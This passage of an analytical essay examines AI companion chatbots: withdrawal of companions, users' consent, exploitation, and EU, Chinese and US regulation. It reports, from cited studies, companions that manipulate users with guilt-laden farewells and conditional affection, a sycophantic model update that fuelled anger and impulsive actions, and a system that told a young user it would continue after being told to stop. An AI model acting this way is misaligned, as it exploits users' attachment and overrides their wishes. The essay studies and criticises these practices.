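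Medicine is a closer comparison, because some drugs affect mood and are hard to stop. Patients can depend on such a drug fairly safely when a doctor checks that it still helps and gradually reduces the dose when it doesn't. Companion apps could include similar checks. Cassinadri uses the term "reflective transparency" for a person's ability to judge whether they are meeting their goals and how well their devices support them. An app could help Ines make that judgment by showing her how her evenings have changed over the past year.

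Dependence is also safer when people can replace what they depend on. If an optician closes, another can make the same spectacles. Ines can't get her companion from anyone else, so one company could take it away.

### Rita Leggett and the extended mind

Rita Leggett, the epilepsy patient with the seizure-warning implant, had used the device for several years and come to depend on it when its manufacturer, which was short of money, made her have it removed. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* quotes an earlier study in which she described gaining new abilities that seemed inseparable from the implant. According to that study, the removal caused emotional harm that lasted for years.

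Cassinadri distinguishes several harms in her case. The return of her seizures was a functional harm, and her pain and distress were phenomenological harms. She had also come to see herself as someone who could plan, make decisions and control her own behaviour, and the removal disrupted that self-image.

It may also have removed part of her mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, which holds that mental states can partly consist of things outside the brain. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in the notebook he always uses. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, because a process that would count as mental inside someone's head should also count as mental outside it.

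Suppose somebody tears the page with the address out of Otto's notebook just after he decides to go. If the thesis is true, this is much like erasing Inga's memory. Similarly, removing Leggett's implant would violate her mental integrity even before she felt any distress, and the distress would make the violation more serious. If the mind is only in the brain, the case for a violation has to rest on the effects of the removal.

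*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explores what the extended mind thesis would imply, without arguing that it is true. One surprising implication is that prison could violate people's mental integrity by separating them from their smartphones. Critics also worry about "cognitive bloat", in which far too many objects count as parts of the mind. One stricter version includes only things that continuously influence the person and are influenced by them in return. That would exclude a camera used for a single picture, but it might include a phone.

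Another patient in Leggett's trial, who had tried to ignore her epilepsy, had the opposite reaction to the same kind of implant. It made her feel sick all the time and no longer in control. Cassinadri concludes that a device closely integrated with the brain is part of someone's self only if the person also experiences it that way and can judge whether it serves their aims.

A chatbot could occasionally meet these conditions. Cassinadri discusses devices that record the experiences of people with Alzheimer's disease and help them hold on to their life stories. Erasing such records could damage a person's identity. Losing a chatbot might do similar damage to someone with a failing memory who had told it all about their marriage.

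Most companion users, however, treat the companion as someone else, with its own name and character, so losing it is more like losing a friend than losing part of their own mind.

This difference matters because, on Cassinadri's definition, an influence violates mental integrity only if it bypasses the person's reasoning. Removing part of someone's mind does that. But a user who feels miserable after reading that their companion will disappear on Friday is responding to a reason. So unless the companion was part of the user's mind, withdrawing it probably doesn't violate their right to mental integrity, however much it hurts. Any violation is more likely to lie in how the company created the attachment.

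### Companies that change or withdraw a companion

Knox and colleagues call this risk "vulnerability to product sunsetting", and it is older than chatbots. People in Japan held mourning ceremonies for Sony's AIBO robot dogs after repair services ended. In 2013, players protested online when Electronic Arts closed *Pet Society*, a game in which they looked after virtual animals. Some of the people who complained after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o were mourning the model.

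A company can also cause a loss without closing a service. In early 2023, for example, a change to erotic role play on Replika caused an outcry. Knox and colleagues note that an update can feel like losing a companion if it changes the companion's behaviour enough. Such an update may even be more confusing than a closure. AIBO owners kept the dog and could remember it as it was, but an updated companion can have the same name and face and refuse what it used to accept.

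The complaints show that some people grieved, but not how many or for how long. Research on smaller disruptions gives some idea of how attached users were before the recent controversies. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed 14,081 posts and comments from Replika's Reddit forum between March 2017 and the start of 2021. They used reports of faults, such as a companion forgetting what it had been told, because people often reveal what they expected from a relationship when something disrupts it. They found intimate language in about half of the posts and comments, and concluded that faults distress users.

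This suggests that people formed attachments even to the much simpler chatbots of the time, but it is weak evidence of grief. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I love", which could also match a post about loving the app's new colours. The software that rated the posts' emotional tone gave them slightly positive scores on average, even those about functional errors. These scores are also hard to interpret, because such software tends to treat the word "love" as positive even when the writer is describing a loss.

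The sadness that participants felt near the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial is better evidence that losing a companion can hurt even after a short attachment, but it doesn't show lasting harm. Companies could find out much more, because they usually know in advance that they will withdraw a companion. They could survey users before announcing the withdrawal and again six months later, and compare them with similar users whose companion hadn't changed.

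How long a loss lasts should affect whether it counts as a mental harm. In Cassinadri's example, a spy briefly takes over the device that programs a patient's brain stimulator, and this does no mental harm. A prolonged lockout would be a mental harm, because it would deprive the patient of something their well-being depends on. By the same reasoning, an overnight outage of an AI companion is usually just a nuisance, but a permanent closure could seriously harm someone who relied on the companion to get through each day.

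### Do users have a claim on the company?

The right to psychological continuity might seem to give users a stronger claim, since it protects people's identity and habits of thought. Suppose a man has considered himself married to his companion for three years and plans his days around its messages. If the company withdraws the companion, he may no longer know how to describe his own life. Leggett's sense of who she was suffered a similar disruption, and Cassinadri thinks this violated her right to psychological continuity.

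But other events disrupt people's identities without violating their rights. A wife may leave her husband, and an employer may close the factory where someone has worked for thirty years. A right against such disruption would force people to stay in relationships and companies to run unprofitable services forever. The factory is the better comparison for a companion app, and employers who close a factory often owe their workers notice and some help finding other work. Psychological continuity similarly seems to support limits on how a company ends a companion, but not a ban on ending it.

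Advance notice of losing a companion would give users time to say goodbye and make other arrangements. Letting them export their conversations and the companion's stored memories would also help. Some critics of the extended mind thesis argue that external objects matter less than parts of the brain because people can replace them. But Otto, the man with Alzheimer's in the thesis's best-known example, could replace the notebook he relies on for memory only if he had a copy. Similarly, an export would preserve what a user had recorded, although it wouldn't bring back the companion's manner.

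Knox and colleagues suggest going further, with insurance that would pay to keep servers running or contracts that would require companies to publish their code. Insurance would be particularly useful when a company runs out of money and may be unable to keep its promises. Publishing the code could let enthusiasts keep a companion going, but nobody could then reliably correct its faults. If a regulator orders the closure, users can fairly blame the company for having made no plans, but not for the closure itself.

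The claim is stronger if the company encouraged the attachment. Knox and colleagues think a sudden closure may amount to deception, because users discover that commercial decisions shaped a relationship that seemed genuine. But their definition of deception requires wilful misrepresentation, so a company that clearly warned users the service might end hasn't deceived them about that. If a company's companion promised to be there forever, the company may well have deceived users, who would then have a complaint that doesn't depend on any theory of mental integrity.

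### If the companion was harmful

Grief doesn't show that a relationship was good for someone. People grieve for partners who treated them badly, and they may also miss an AI companion that made them worse off.

Before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its main interface, it had withdrawn one especially sycophantic update to the model. Knox and colleagues recount that the company said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some of the warmth that users later missed may have been close to the behaviour that caused concern, so a company that restored everything users asked for could also restore the harm.

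Cassinadri deals with this conflict by giving the person priority over the device. Even a device that has become part of someone's mind deserves protection only because of its importance to that person. If it begins to manipulate them, it undermines the reason for protecting it. On this view, a company has no duty to preserve a companion's manipulative behaviour, even if the user is attached to the companion.

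That doesn't justify switching the companion off overnight. If its farewells make users feel guilty, the company can remove those and keep its humour and its memory of the user's life. If the whole relationship is harmful, then unless someone is in immediate danger, ending it gradually may be kinder, for the same reason that doctors often reduce a drug slowly. The company should also have to show that the companion was harmful, because it could otherwise claim harm as an excuse to close any service that was losing money.

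Designers could plan from the start for how a relationship with a companion will end. Knox and colleagues recall Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which distressed many children by dying when neglected. Some versions could instead grow up, find a partner and leave. Knox and colleagues suggest that AI companions might similarly become more independent over time, or develop a wish for long periods of rest.

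A story like this works for a toy because everyone knows it is a story. Some companion users aren't sure. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew their companion was a program but feared it would be left alone or erased if they could no longer talk to it. Telling this person that the companion now wants to rest might comfort them, but it would also confirm the belief that made leaving hard. If the company has good reason to think the companion can't suffer, it would do better to say so.

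## Does the user's consent settle the matter?

Consent can make an influence on someone's mind acceptable, but only if they agreed to that particular influence. Someone who installs a companion app has agreed to have a companion, but usually not to the techniques that keep them talking to it. Those techniques may also be harder to refuse after a year than on the first evening.

### Can people waive the right?

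Ienca and Andorno count an interference as a threat to mental integrity only if the person hasn't given informed consent. Cassinadri agrees, but points out that a treatment can damage someone's mental integrity without violating their right to it. Suppose a patient accepts deep brain stimulation and feels much better, but their personality changes slightly. This change violates the right if nobody told the patient it could happen. If the doctors explained the possibility beforehand, the patient waived part of the right in exchange for relief.

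By the same reasoning, Ines, the translator who stopped having dinner with her friends, could knowingly trade some of her ease in company for evenings with her companion, but only if somebody had first told her about the trade.

Ienca and Andorno think the right to mental integrity should protect patients from deep brain stimulation when its harm is out of proportion to its benefit, even though patients always consent to it. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, under which treatment doesn't violate the right if the patient consents. Perhaps the wrong is in offering the treatment. A surgeon shouldn't propose an operation that will probably do far more harm than good, even to a patient who would agree to it, and a company may similarly be wrong to offer a harmful feature that many users would accept.

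According to Cassinadri, Wajnerman-Paz and colleagues go further, tying mental integrity to human dignity and arguing that people can't give up some aspects of it even if they want to. This fits the definition in *A healthcare approach to mental integrity*, which concerns healthy mental function rather than control. If a chatbot ruins someone's concentration, it harms their mental function even if they consented. But that shows only that consent doesn't prevent the damage. Anyone who appeals to dignity still has to explain why a person isn't free to accept it.

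Cassinadri tentatively accepts that nobody can waive a small core of mental integrity, the capacity to control one's own mind. Consent matters because people can choose for themselves, so it would be odd if a single choice could permanently destroy that ability. Temporary loss is different, since people accept general anaesthetics. Very few users of AI companions risk losing this core. A man who spends every evening with an AI partner can usually still decide to stop, though someone deep in a delusion perhaps can't. For most users, then, whether they really consented matters more than this limit on what they can consent to.

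### An adult's choice of an AI partner

Cognitive liberty includes the freedom to alter one's own mental states, so it can count against a ban on AI companions as well as against covert influence. According to *The various faces of vulnerability*, the legal scholar Marc Blitz compares it to people's freedom to choose or refuse surgery.

Suppose a divorced man of fifty pays for an AI partner. He knows it is a program and has read about the risk of dependence. His sister finds the relationship sad and wants the government to ban such apps.

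He could reply that he knows better than she does what his evenings were like before. The law lets people marry partners whom their whole family distrusts, even though they can lose savings and sleep over those marriages. If his attachment to the companion made his consent invalid, nobody in love could consent to anything. A ban would also hurt people with few other sources of affection most, and the trials so far don't show that a companion would leave him worse off.

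Choosing whom to be close to is also part of how people work out who they are. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that companion chatbots can support autonomy by helping users seek connection and build an identity. A regulator who overruled the man to protect his autonomy would take away one of the ways he exercises it.

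This is a strong case against banning AI partners for adults, even if some adults choose badly. It helps the company much less, because it defends the man's choice of a partner but not the company's tactics. If the app sends tender messages at random times to keep him checking his phone, he didn't freely choose that unless he knew about it.

### What users agree to

A patient who agrees to an operation on one knee hasn't agreed to an operation on the other. Ines likewise agreed to use a companion app, but not to the schedule of its messages. A line in the terms of service about "personalised engagement" wouldn't change this, because she couldn't tell from it what the company was going to do.

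A company can't ask permission for every design decision, and users would stop reading if it tried. It would be sensible to seek separate consent only for features that influence users without giving them reasons and that could change those users significantly.

Slow effects are harder to consent to. Teo and colleagues point out that the law usually protects vulnerable people by identifying them in advance, for example as children or consumers, whereas someone who uses an AI companion may become vulnerable through the relationship. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant who talked to a chatbot called Gackt about a real-life romance and then wrote, "Let's date instead." The participant proposed the change, so calling it an interference would be strange. But someone who opens an app to talk about a real-life romance probably hasn't considered the risks of starting one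 with the chatbot. The company can't predict how each user will change, but it can find out how often users become dependent and tell new users.

Influence can also weaken the judgement that later consent relies on. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes experiments in which people who saw a chatbot as more humanlike worried less about privacy and were more willing to disclose personal information. So a companion that asks for permission to remember more may already have made the user less cautious. *Consent in flux* discusses a similar problem with brain-computer interfaces, which can become part of the person who has to consent to them.

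Teo and colleagues worry that users will act on an emotional bond instead of making an informed, rational choice. That contrast seems too sharp, since people reasonably do things for those they love. The problem with a user's bond to an AI system is that a company can adjust it and profit from what it leads the user to accept.

People also have to be able to withdraw their consent. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described AI companions that claimed to need them and made their love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. One companion constantly asked a user to reassure him that she loved him. When another user's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious it was to her. Participants felt pressure to stay or to come back. Their accounts don't show how common this is, but someone who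 stays because leaving seems cruel isn't freely consenting to continue.

### Have users accepted the risk?

Companies sued over users' mental health have argued that the users understood what kind of service they were using and used it voluntarily, a defence known as assumption of risk. In the MediaLaws article, Mantelero calls this defence a fallacy when the service is addictive, and notes that the same argument is familiar from tobacco. Addiction undermines the free choice that voluntary use requires.

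The argument that addiction undermines consent is stronger for long-time users than for new ones. Nobody is addicted to an app they have just installed, so a company could reply that users accepted the risk of addiction when they installed it. But people can accept only the risks they know about. A boxer accepts the risk of being punched, but not of being punched by someone with lead in his gloves. Similarly, a user who knew only that an app offered friendship hasn't accepted the risks of a reward schedule that the company didn't disclose.

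Mantelero also says that a free choice can't be influenced by factors that affect self-determination. Taken literally, this would invalidate too many choices, because loneliness can affect self-determination but lonely people can still consent. The argument is more convincing if it covers only users who have lost control of their use, and nobody knows how many have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence as involving craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception. If a user in that condition says they are happy to continue, that is weak evidence of consent.

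### Exploitation that consent can't excuse

Mantelero argues that addicted users haven't truly consented. Ligthart's *Enslaving Minds* (2025) considers whether the law should forbid some influences on the mind even when people truly consent to them.

Ligthart asks what freedom of thought prohibits. Lawyers usually treat this right as absolute, so it should cover only wrongs that nothing could justify. Manipulation is a poor fit because it is sometimes justifiable, as when a government nudges people to get vaccinated. Exploitation fits better because it is the central wrong behind the absolute bans on slavery and servitude. Those bans apply whether or not the victim agreed. When states negotiated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, they rejected a proposal to ban only "involuntary" servitude because nobody should be able to "contract himself into bondage".

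Ligthart borrows three conditions for identifying severe exploitation from the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic. The exploiter abuses someone's vulnerability, gains excessively from it, and does so over a period of time. A fairly clear example is a lucrative game or social network whose addictive design harms its users psychologically and financially. A program that played on people's cognitive weaknesses to help them stop smoking probably wouldn't count, because it would take little from them compared with the benefit.

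A companion app might meet all three conditions if it used lonely people's fear of rejection to sell them upgrades month after month. Excessive gain is the hardest to establish. The company might earn only ten dollars a month from someone who is losing sleep and friends, so its gain seems excessive only when compared with the user's loss. Ligthart admits that weighing gains against losses is hard to reconcile with an absolute right, and also doubts that the abuse always has to continue over time, since a single dose of a drug that made someone fall in love would seem to violate freedom of thought.

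Ligthart concludes this tentatively and acknowledges a competing liberal tradition that respects voluntary choices even when they are "patently unwise". Ligthart doesn't claim the analogy with slavery is perfect, and it seems remote for most chatbots, since users can delete an app. But the approach answers part of the objection to paternalism. A ban on exploitation restricts the company and leaves the divorced man free to have an AI partner. He would lose only the option of an exploitative one, which he may never have wanted.

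### Telling users that it is a machine

Someone who thinks they are confiding in a human hasn't consented to confiding in a program. A notice that the chatbot is a machine can prevent this serious mistake.

Most companion users don't make this mistake, however. Huang and colleagues found that people attached emotional significance to their conversations even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) similarly describes users who know that a chatbot follows a program but still attribute intentions to it. Researchers have known about this tendency since 1966 and call it the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot.

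Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, report that knowing a system is artificial can even increase trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious users. This makes sense if those users fear another person's judgement, but the company may still keep a record of what they say.

Repeating the notice may not help either. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a commentary by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that mandatory reminders will do much for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot. They also think reminders could make isolated users more distressed. Their commentary is an argument, not an experimental result. They want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (Michigan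 State University, 2026).

More detailed information would be a better basis for consent. Frei and Sparzynski want companies to explain that companions can't feel emotions or return a user's empathy. Teo and colleagues would also have them explain how developers train the chatbot and what its benefits and dangers could be. They also point out that a label is of little use if the product doesn't match it, as when a companion labeled as having no feelings says it is lonely.

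Even if the company told Ines exactly how it times its tender messages, she could still feel the urge to check her phone. She would also need a way to turn the messages off.

### Children

A child can agree to use an AI companion without being able to judge how it might affect them over several years. Ligthart quotes European Commission guidelines that mention children's susceptibility to pressure, lack of self-control and limited understanding of long-term consequences.

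Parents can consent for a child, but only in the child's interests, so a parent's approval wouldn't excuse a harmful companion app. Ienca and Andorno imagine a child whose brain stimulator reduces the symptoms of a neurological disorder but also causes a disturbing change in personality. If the parents refuse to let doctors remove the stimulator, they could be acting against the child's right to psychological continuity.

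Namvarpour and colleagues studied posts by young users, one of whom described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Another had told the system to stop, and it openly replied that it would continue. The researchers worry that this could teach teenagers to see consent as negotiable. A child's agreement should therefore count for little in the company's defence, but a chatbot should stop whenever a child tells it to, even if an adult has approved the app.

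### People in crisis

Adults who can normally decide for themselves may be unable to do so during a psychotic episode or when they are suicidal. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that chatbots may delay a referral to a human, and that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot can't provide care in a crisis. If a chatbot has been reinforcing a delusion, the user may ask for more of the agreement that is making them worse.

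Someone in this state might beg a chatbot to keep talking and not mention a helpline. The company should take the request seriously but can't treat it as decisive, just as a team doctor can't let a concussed player decide whether to return to the pitch.

Bluntly reminding users that nobody is there could be the wrong response. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think such reminders could add to the distress of someone who came to a chatbot out of loneliness, and might do less harm in calmer conversations. It might be better to let users decide, while they are well, whom the app should encourage them to contact in a crisis. Some psychiatric patients already make similar advance statements about their treatment.

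### Consent that would count

Consent is most convincing when the user makes an informed choice about a particular feature and can easily reverse it. Suppose Ines's app has a "surprise messages" setting. A short explanation says that the companion will write at irregular times, that this makes many people check their phones more often, and that the company benefits when they do. The setting is off until she turns it on, and the rest of the app works either way. If she turns it on, she has agreed to this influence in a way that she didn't by installing the app.

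The company should ask her in its own name, because a request from the companion would draw on her attachment to it. It should ask again after a few months, once she knows what the messages are like, and ideally after a week or two without them. She should be able to turn them off with one tap, and the companion shouldn't say it is hurt if she does.

Users could agree to some tactics that would otherwise be objectionable. Some people might enjoy a companion that acts jealous and sulks when they leave, as others enjoy a melodrama. If they chose that character knowing how it would behave, and can end the performance with a single word, the sulking is closer to fiction than to pressure. But if the companion ignores the word, or the user no longer feels able to say it, the company can't rely on their consent.

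## What do existing laws require?

European human rights law protects mental integrity by name, but it doesn't bind companies directly, and courts have said little about what mental integrity covers. The laws that bind companies deal mainly with suicide, children, severe harm and whether users know they are talking to a machine. They offer much less protection to an adult who slowly becomes dependent on a companion app.

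### Human rights that protect the mind

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". According to Mantelero's MediaLaws article, the drafters were responding to technologies that interfere with the brain in ways that protecting the body didn't adequately address.

The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also covers countries outside the EU, such as Britain, doesn't mention mental integrity. But the European Court of Human Rights treats psychological integrity as part of the right to respect for private life in Article 8. The court has applied this protection to bullying at school, well-founded fear of physical abuse and defamatory publications (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, *The Right to Personal Integrity*, 2025).

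Freedom of thought appears in Article 10 of the Charter and Article 9 of the Convention, alongside freedom of conscience and religion. Governments may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but nothing can justify interfering with the thoughts themselves, so lawyers call this right absolute. Mental integrity is a qualified right, which means that under Article 8 of the Convention a government may interfere with it if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose and is proportionate. The most severe interferences can also breach the absolute ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment.

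Mantelero thinks that freedom of thought applies when chatbots manipulate what users think, and that the law should prohibit chatbots that do this. But freedom of thought is an absolute right, so a chatbot's benefits can't be weighed against its influence. This problem led Ligthart to look to exploitation instead. Mental integrity allows such weighing, so it probably suits most companion apps better.

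None of these rights gives users a simple way to sue a company. The Convention binds the states that signed it, so people can bring cases under it only against states. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has let workers rely on a few Charter rights against private employers, including the right to paid holiday, but it is unclear whether users could rely on Article 3 against companies.

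The rights still affect companies indirectly. States have some duty to protect people from one another, so a user could argue that a government violated their rights by leaving companion apps unregulated. Courts also have to interpret EU legislation consistently with the Charter.

Courts have not yet decided whether someone can violate psychological integrity without causing mental harm or distress. Ligthart and colleagues give the example of secretly making a person happier with antidepressants, as the barista did to his customer. The European Court of Human Rights requires effects that are "sufficiently adverse", but hasn't explained when a change to someone's mind meets that standard.

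The threshold for interfering with the body is low: even a quick, usually painless cheek swab interferes with a person's rights under Article 8 if it is taken against their will. If the European Court of Human Rights treated the mind similarly, a companion app's hidden mood-lifting tone might count as an interference, but it would not if the court required distress. The EU's Court of Justice has not clearly settled the matter either. A June 2025 case that raised the right to physical and mental integrity was about employers requiring vaccination, according to Europeanrights.eu.

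### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does bind companies. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain kinds of manipulation and has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four elements, all of which have to be present:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
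2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

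There also has to be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the law differently.

Any companion app sold in the EU meets the first element. The second element resembles the idea of bypassing influence. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include sounds too quiet to notice, and its examples of manipulation include background audio that alters mood. The ban also covers influences that people notice but can't resist. These could include affectionate messages sent at random times, or a farewell that makes users feel guilty even though they know the chatbot has no feelings.

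But the element covers deception as well as bypassing. Flattering a novelist about a weak manuscript could therefore be a deceptive technique under the Act if it undermined the novelist's ability to choose freely.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system might learn manipulative techniques because training with human feedback rewards them. But the ban doesn't apply if the behaviour is incidental and the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent harm.

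The third element concerns behaviour and decisions, whereas a right to mental integrity protects mental states. Suppose the hidden tone makes users slightly happier for an hour but doesn't affect their decisions or behaviour. Although the tone is a subliminal technique, the ban doesn't cover it, whether or not it causes harm. Changes to opinions and beliefs matter under the Act only as part of how someone decides or acts.

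Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but the guidelines let them consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised. This exception could matter for companion apps, since an app that remembers a user's fears may influence that user in ways that wouldn't work on anyone else.

For the fourth element, the Commission's guidelines give two examples about companion apps. In the first, which illustrates psychological harm, an app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent. This encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. In the second, an app has human-like features that make it more appealing and engaging, but the ban doesn't cover it because it isn't likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The two apps could look much the same at launch,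 so a designer can't tell from these examples which features to remove.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. As with manipulation, the system must materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the ban rests on the assumption that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

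The rule fits some concerns about children well. One of the Commission's examples is a game that gives children personalised, unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively. Another is a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long a child spends with it and distorts the child's understanding of human relationships. The guidelines list reduced social skills among the possible long-term effects of addictive design, so they cover functional harm in children at least to some extent.

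Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b). The European Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so it isn't a specific social or economic situation. A company that exploits loneliness could still break the manipulation ban, but a regulator would have to prove that the app impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. This is awkward because isolated people seem to be at particular risk of becoming dependent on chatbots. Lonely children get the extra protection because of their age, and lonely pensioners may too, but loneliness alone doesn't qualify a 40-year-old.

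The two bans overlap with Cassinadri's definition of a violation of mental integrity, but neither matches it exactly:

| Cassinadri's condition | Manipulation: Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation: Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant bypassing influence | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that impairs an informed decision | Exploiting a listed vulnerability in a way that distorts behaviour |
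| No informed consent | Not an element, but consent can show that a technique isn't manipulative | Not an element |
| Mental harm | Significant harm of any kind, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm of any kind, actual or reasonably likely |

In the Commission's example, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach languages isn't manipulative if the company is open about the techniques and users freely agree to them. By the same reasoning, a companion app that asked Ines before sending surprise messages would be much safer legally than one that didn't.

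### Slow dependence and "significant harm"

The Act doesn't exclude harm that develops slowly. The guidelines say that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious at first. They also say that a regulator looking at addiction-like behaviour needn't wait for the harm to happen if it is reasonably likely. Mantelero argues that addictive chatbots clearly meet the threshold.

That seems right for the worst cases, if the chatbot caused the harm, but most dependence is milder. To decide whether harm is significant, regulators should consider its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether its effects accumulate. But the European Commission adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". If an app made a million people slightly lonelier, the total harm might be large, but the ban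 might not cover any of it.

Ines, the contented translator, made hundreds of small decisions to stay in, none of which noticeably harmed her. The guidelines describe psychological harm as damage to mental health and to psychological and emotional well-being. An adult who has lost some social ability but feels fine doesn't clearly fit that description. The office worker who can't cut down fits it better.

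A regulator would still have to establish whether the system caused the harm. A company isn't responsible for harm from outside events it couldn't reasonably foresee, and the guidelines include the example of a user who becomes depressed because of something in their personal life. Heavy chatbot users often have such difficulties. The chatbot trials described earlier lasted four weeks at most, so the regulator would have little experimental evidence about the effects of a year of use.

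A company that breaks Article 5 can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines say the size of the penalties is part of the reason regulators should interpret the bans narrowly.

Consumer law might cover some of the milder cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, even if no significant harm results. That fits an AI companion that uses affection to sell upgrades, but less obviously one that only keeps someone talking.

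Colarocco (2026), in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, raises a different objection, that Article 5 covers manipulation only when an AI system carries it out. A company could legally produce the same compulsive use without AI by tuning an endlessly scrolling feed through ordinary experiments on its users. The objection is less serious for companion chatbots, which are plainly AI systems, but it could still matter for features around them, such as a daily streak or a simple timer that triggers notifications. Colarocco would ban the subversion of people's autonomous decisions regardless of the technology used.

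### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 the Commission published its first review of the bans. According to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary on a Portuguese government website, the Commission had received no reports of breaches. It said it needed more evidence on self-help and emotional support chatbots and would monitor them. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, adds that therapy chatbots of this kind fall outside the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries stricter duties.

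The EU amended the AI Act in July but left its bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, the date given in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

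By contrast, the ban on sexual images depends on explicit consent and doesn't require proof of significant harm. Legislators can evidently write such a rule when they know what they want to forbid. A similar rule for emotional influence would be harder to write, because a regulator can recognise a fake nude much more easily than a manipulative expression of tenderness.

### Laws written for companions

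China introduced the most detailed national rules on emotional dependence in July 2026. As Yang (2026) explains in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, the rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tools for work, education and customer service. This distinction could be hard to apply because people often turn to general assistants for comfort.

In the United States, states have acted first. New York passed its law in 2025, and California followed with SB 243 later that year. According to JCOTS, 16 states had passed chatbot laws in their 2026 sessions by the end of July. Several states, including Colorado, Oregon and Washington, modelled their proposals on California's law.

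| Law | Design | Outcomes and content | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (2026) | The service must stop when the user asks and may not obstruct their exit | Detect distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use | Label AI content, alert users who seem dependent and remind them after two hours |
| New York (2025) | – | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Remind users that the companion isn't human |
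| California, SB 243 (2025) | – | Have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm; no sexual material for known minors | Tell known minors that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break every three hours |
| Typical US state bill (2026) | For minors, limits on unpredictable rewards and manipulative features | Have a crisis protocol and refer users to help | Give regular notices and publish annual safety reports |

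China's rule on leaving comes closest of these laws to protecting adults' mental integrity. It forbids a specific technique, so engineers know what to change, and outsiders can test for it by saying goodbye to the app, without having to prove harm. The rule would likely apply to the needy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

The alert for dependent users looks weaker than the two-hour reminder, which at least gives people information they may have missed. When a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a notice that the content comes from AI. Most users already know that, so the notice gives them little reason to stop.

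Yang reports that large Chinese platforms, including Doubao and Qwen, suspended features that let people create their own romantic companions or imitations of dead relatives. Rules meant to reduce emotional dependence may therefore already have caused some users to suddenly lose a companion.

The New York and California laws mostly address emergencies. A requirement to respond to suicidal thoughts could save lives, but it doesn't affect a chatbot that makes an adult dependent without provoking a crisis. California's legislators also exempted smart speakers and video games, and several advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes the industry had asked for. JCOTS criticises vague terms like "reasonable efforts" in such laws, because states usually have no technical agency to define them. Attorneys general normally enforce these laws, but they often lack staff and have many other consumer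 problems to handle.

The 2026 bills come closer to addressing bypassing influence where they limit unpredictable rewards, though these limits usually apply only to minors. California has since gone further on children's safety. The governor signed more than a dozen bills, including requirements that AI companies have safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

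JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate chatbot design for adults too. It proposes banning features that make it harder to leave a chat than to stay, and requiring each chatbot's default version to limit sycophancy. Users could still choose a more intimate version, which would respect the divorced man's wish for an AI partner better than banning such versions would.

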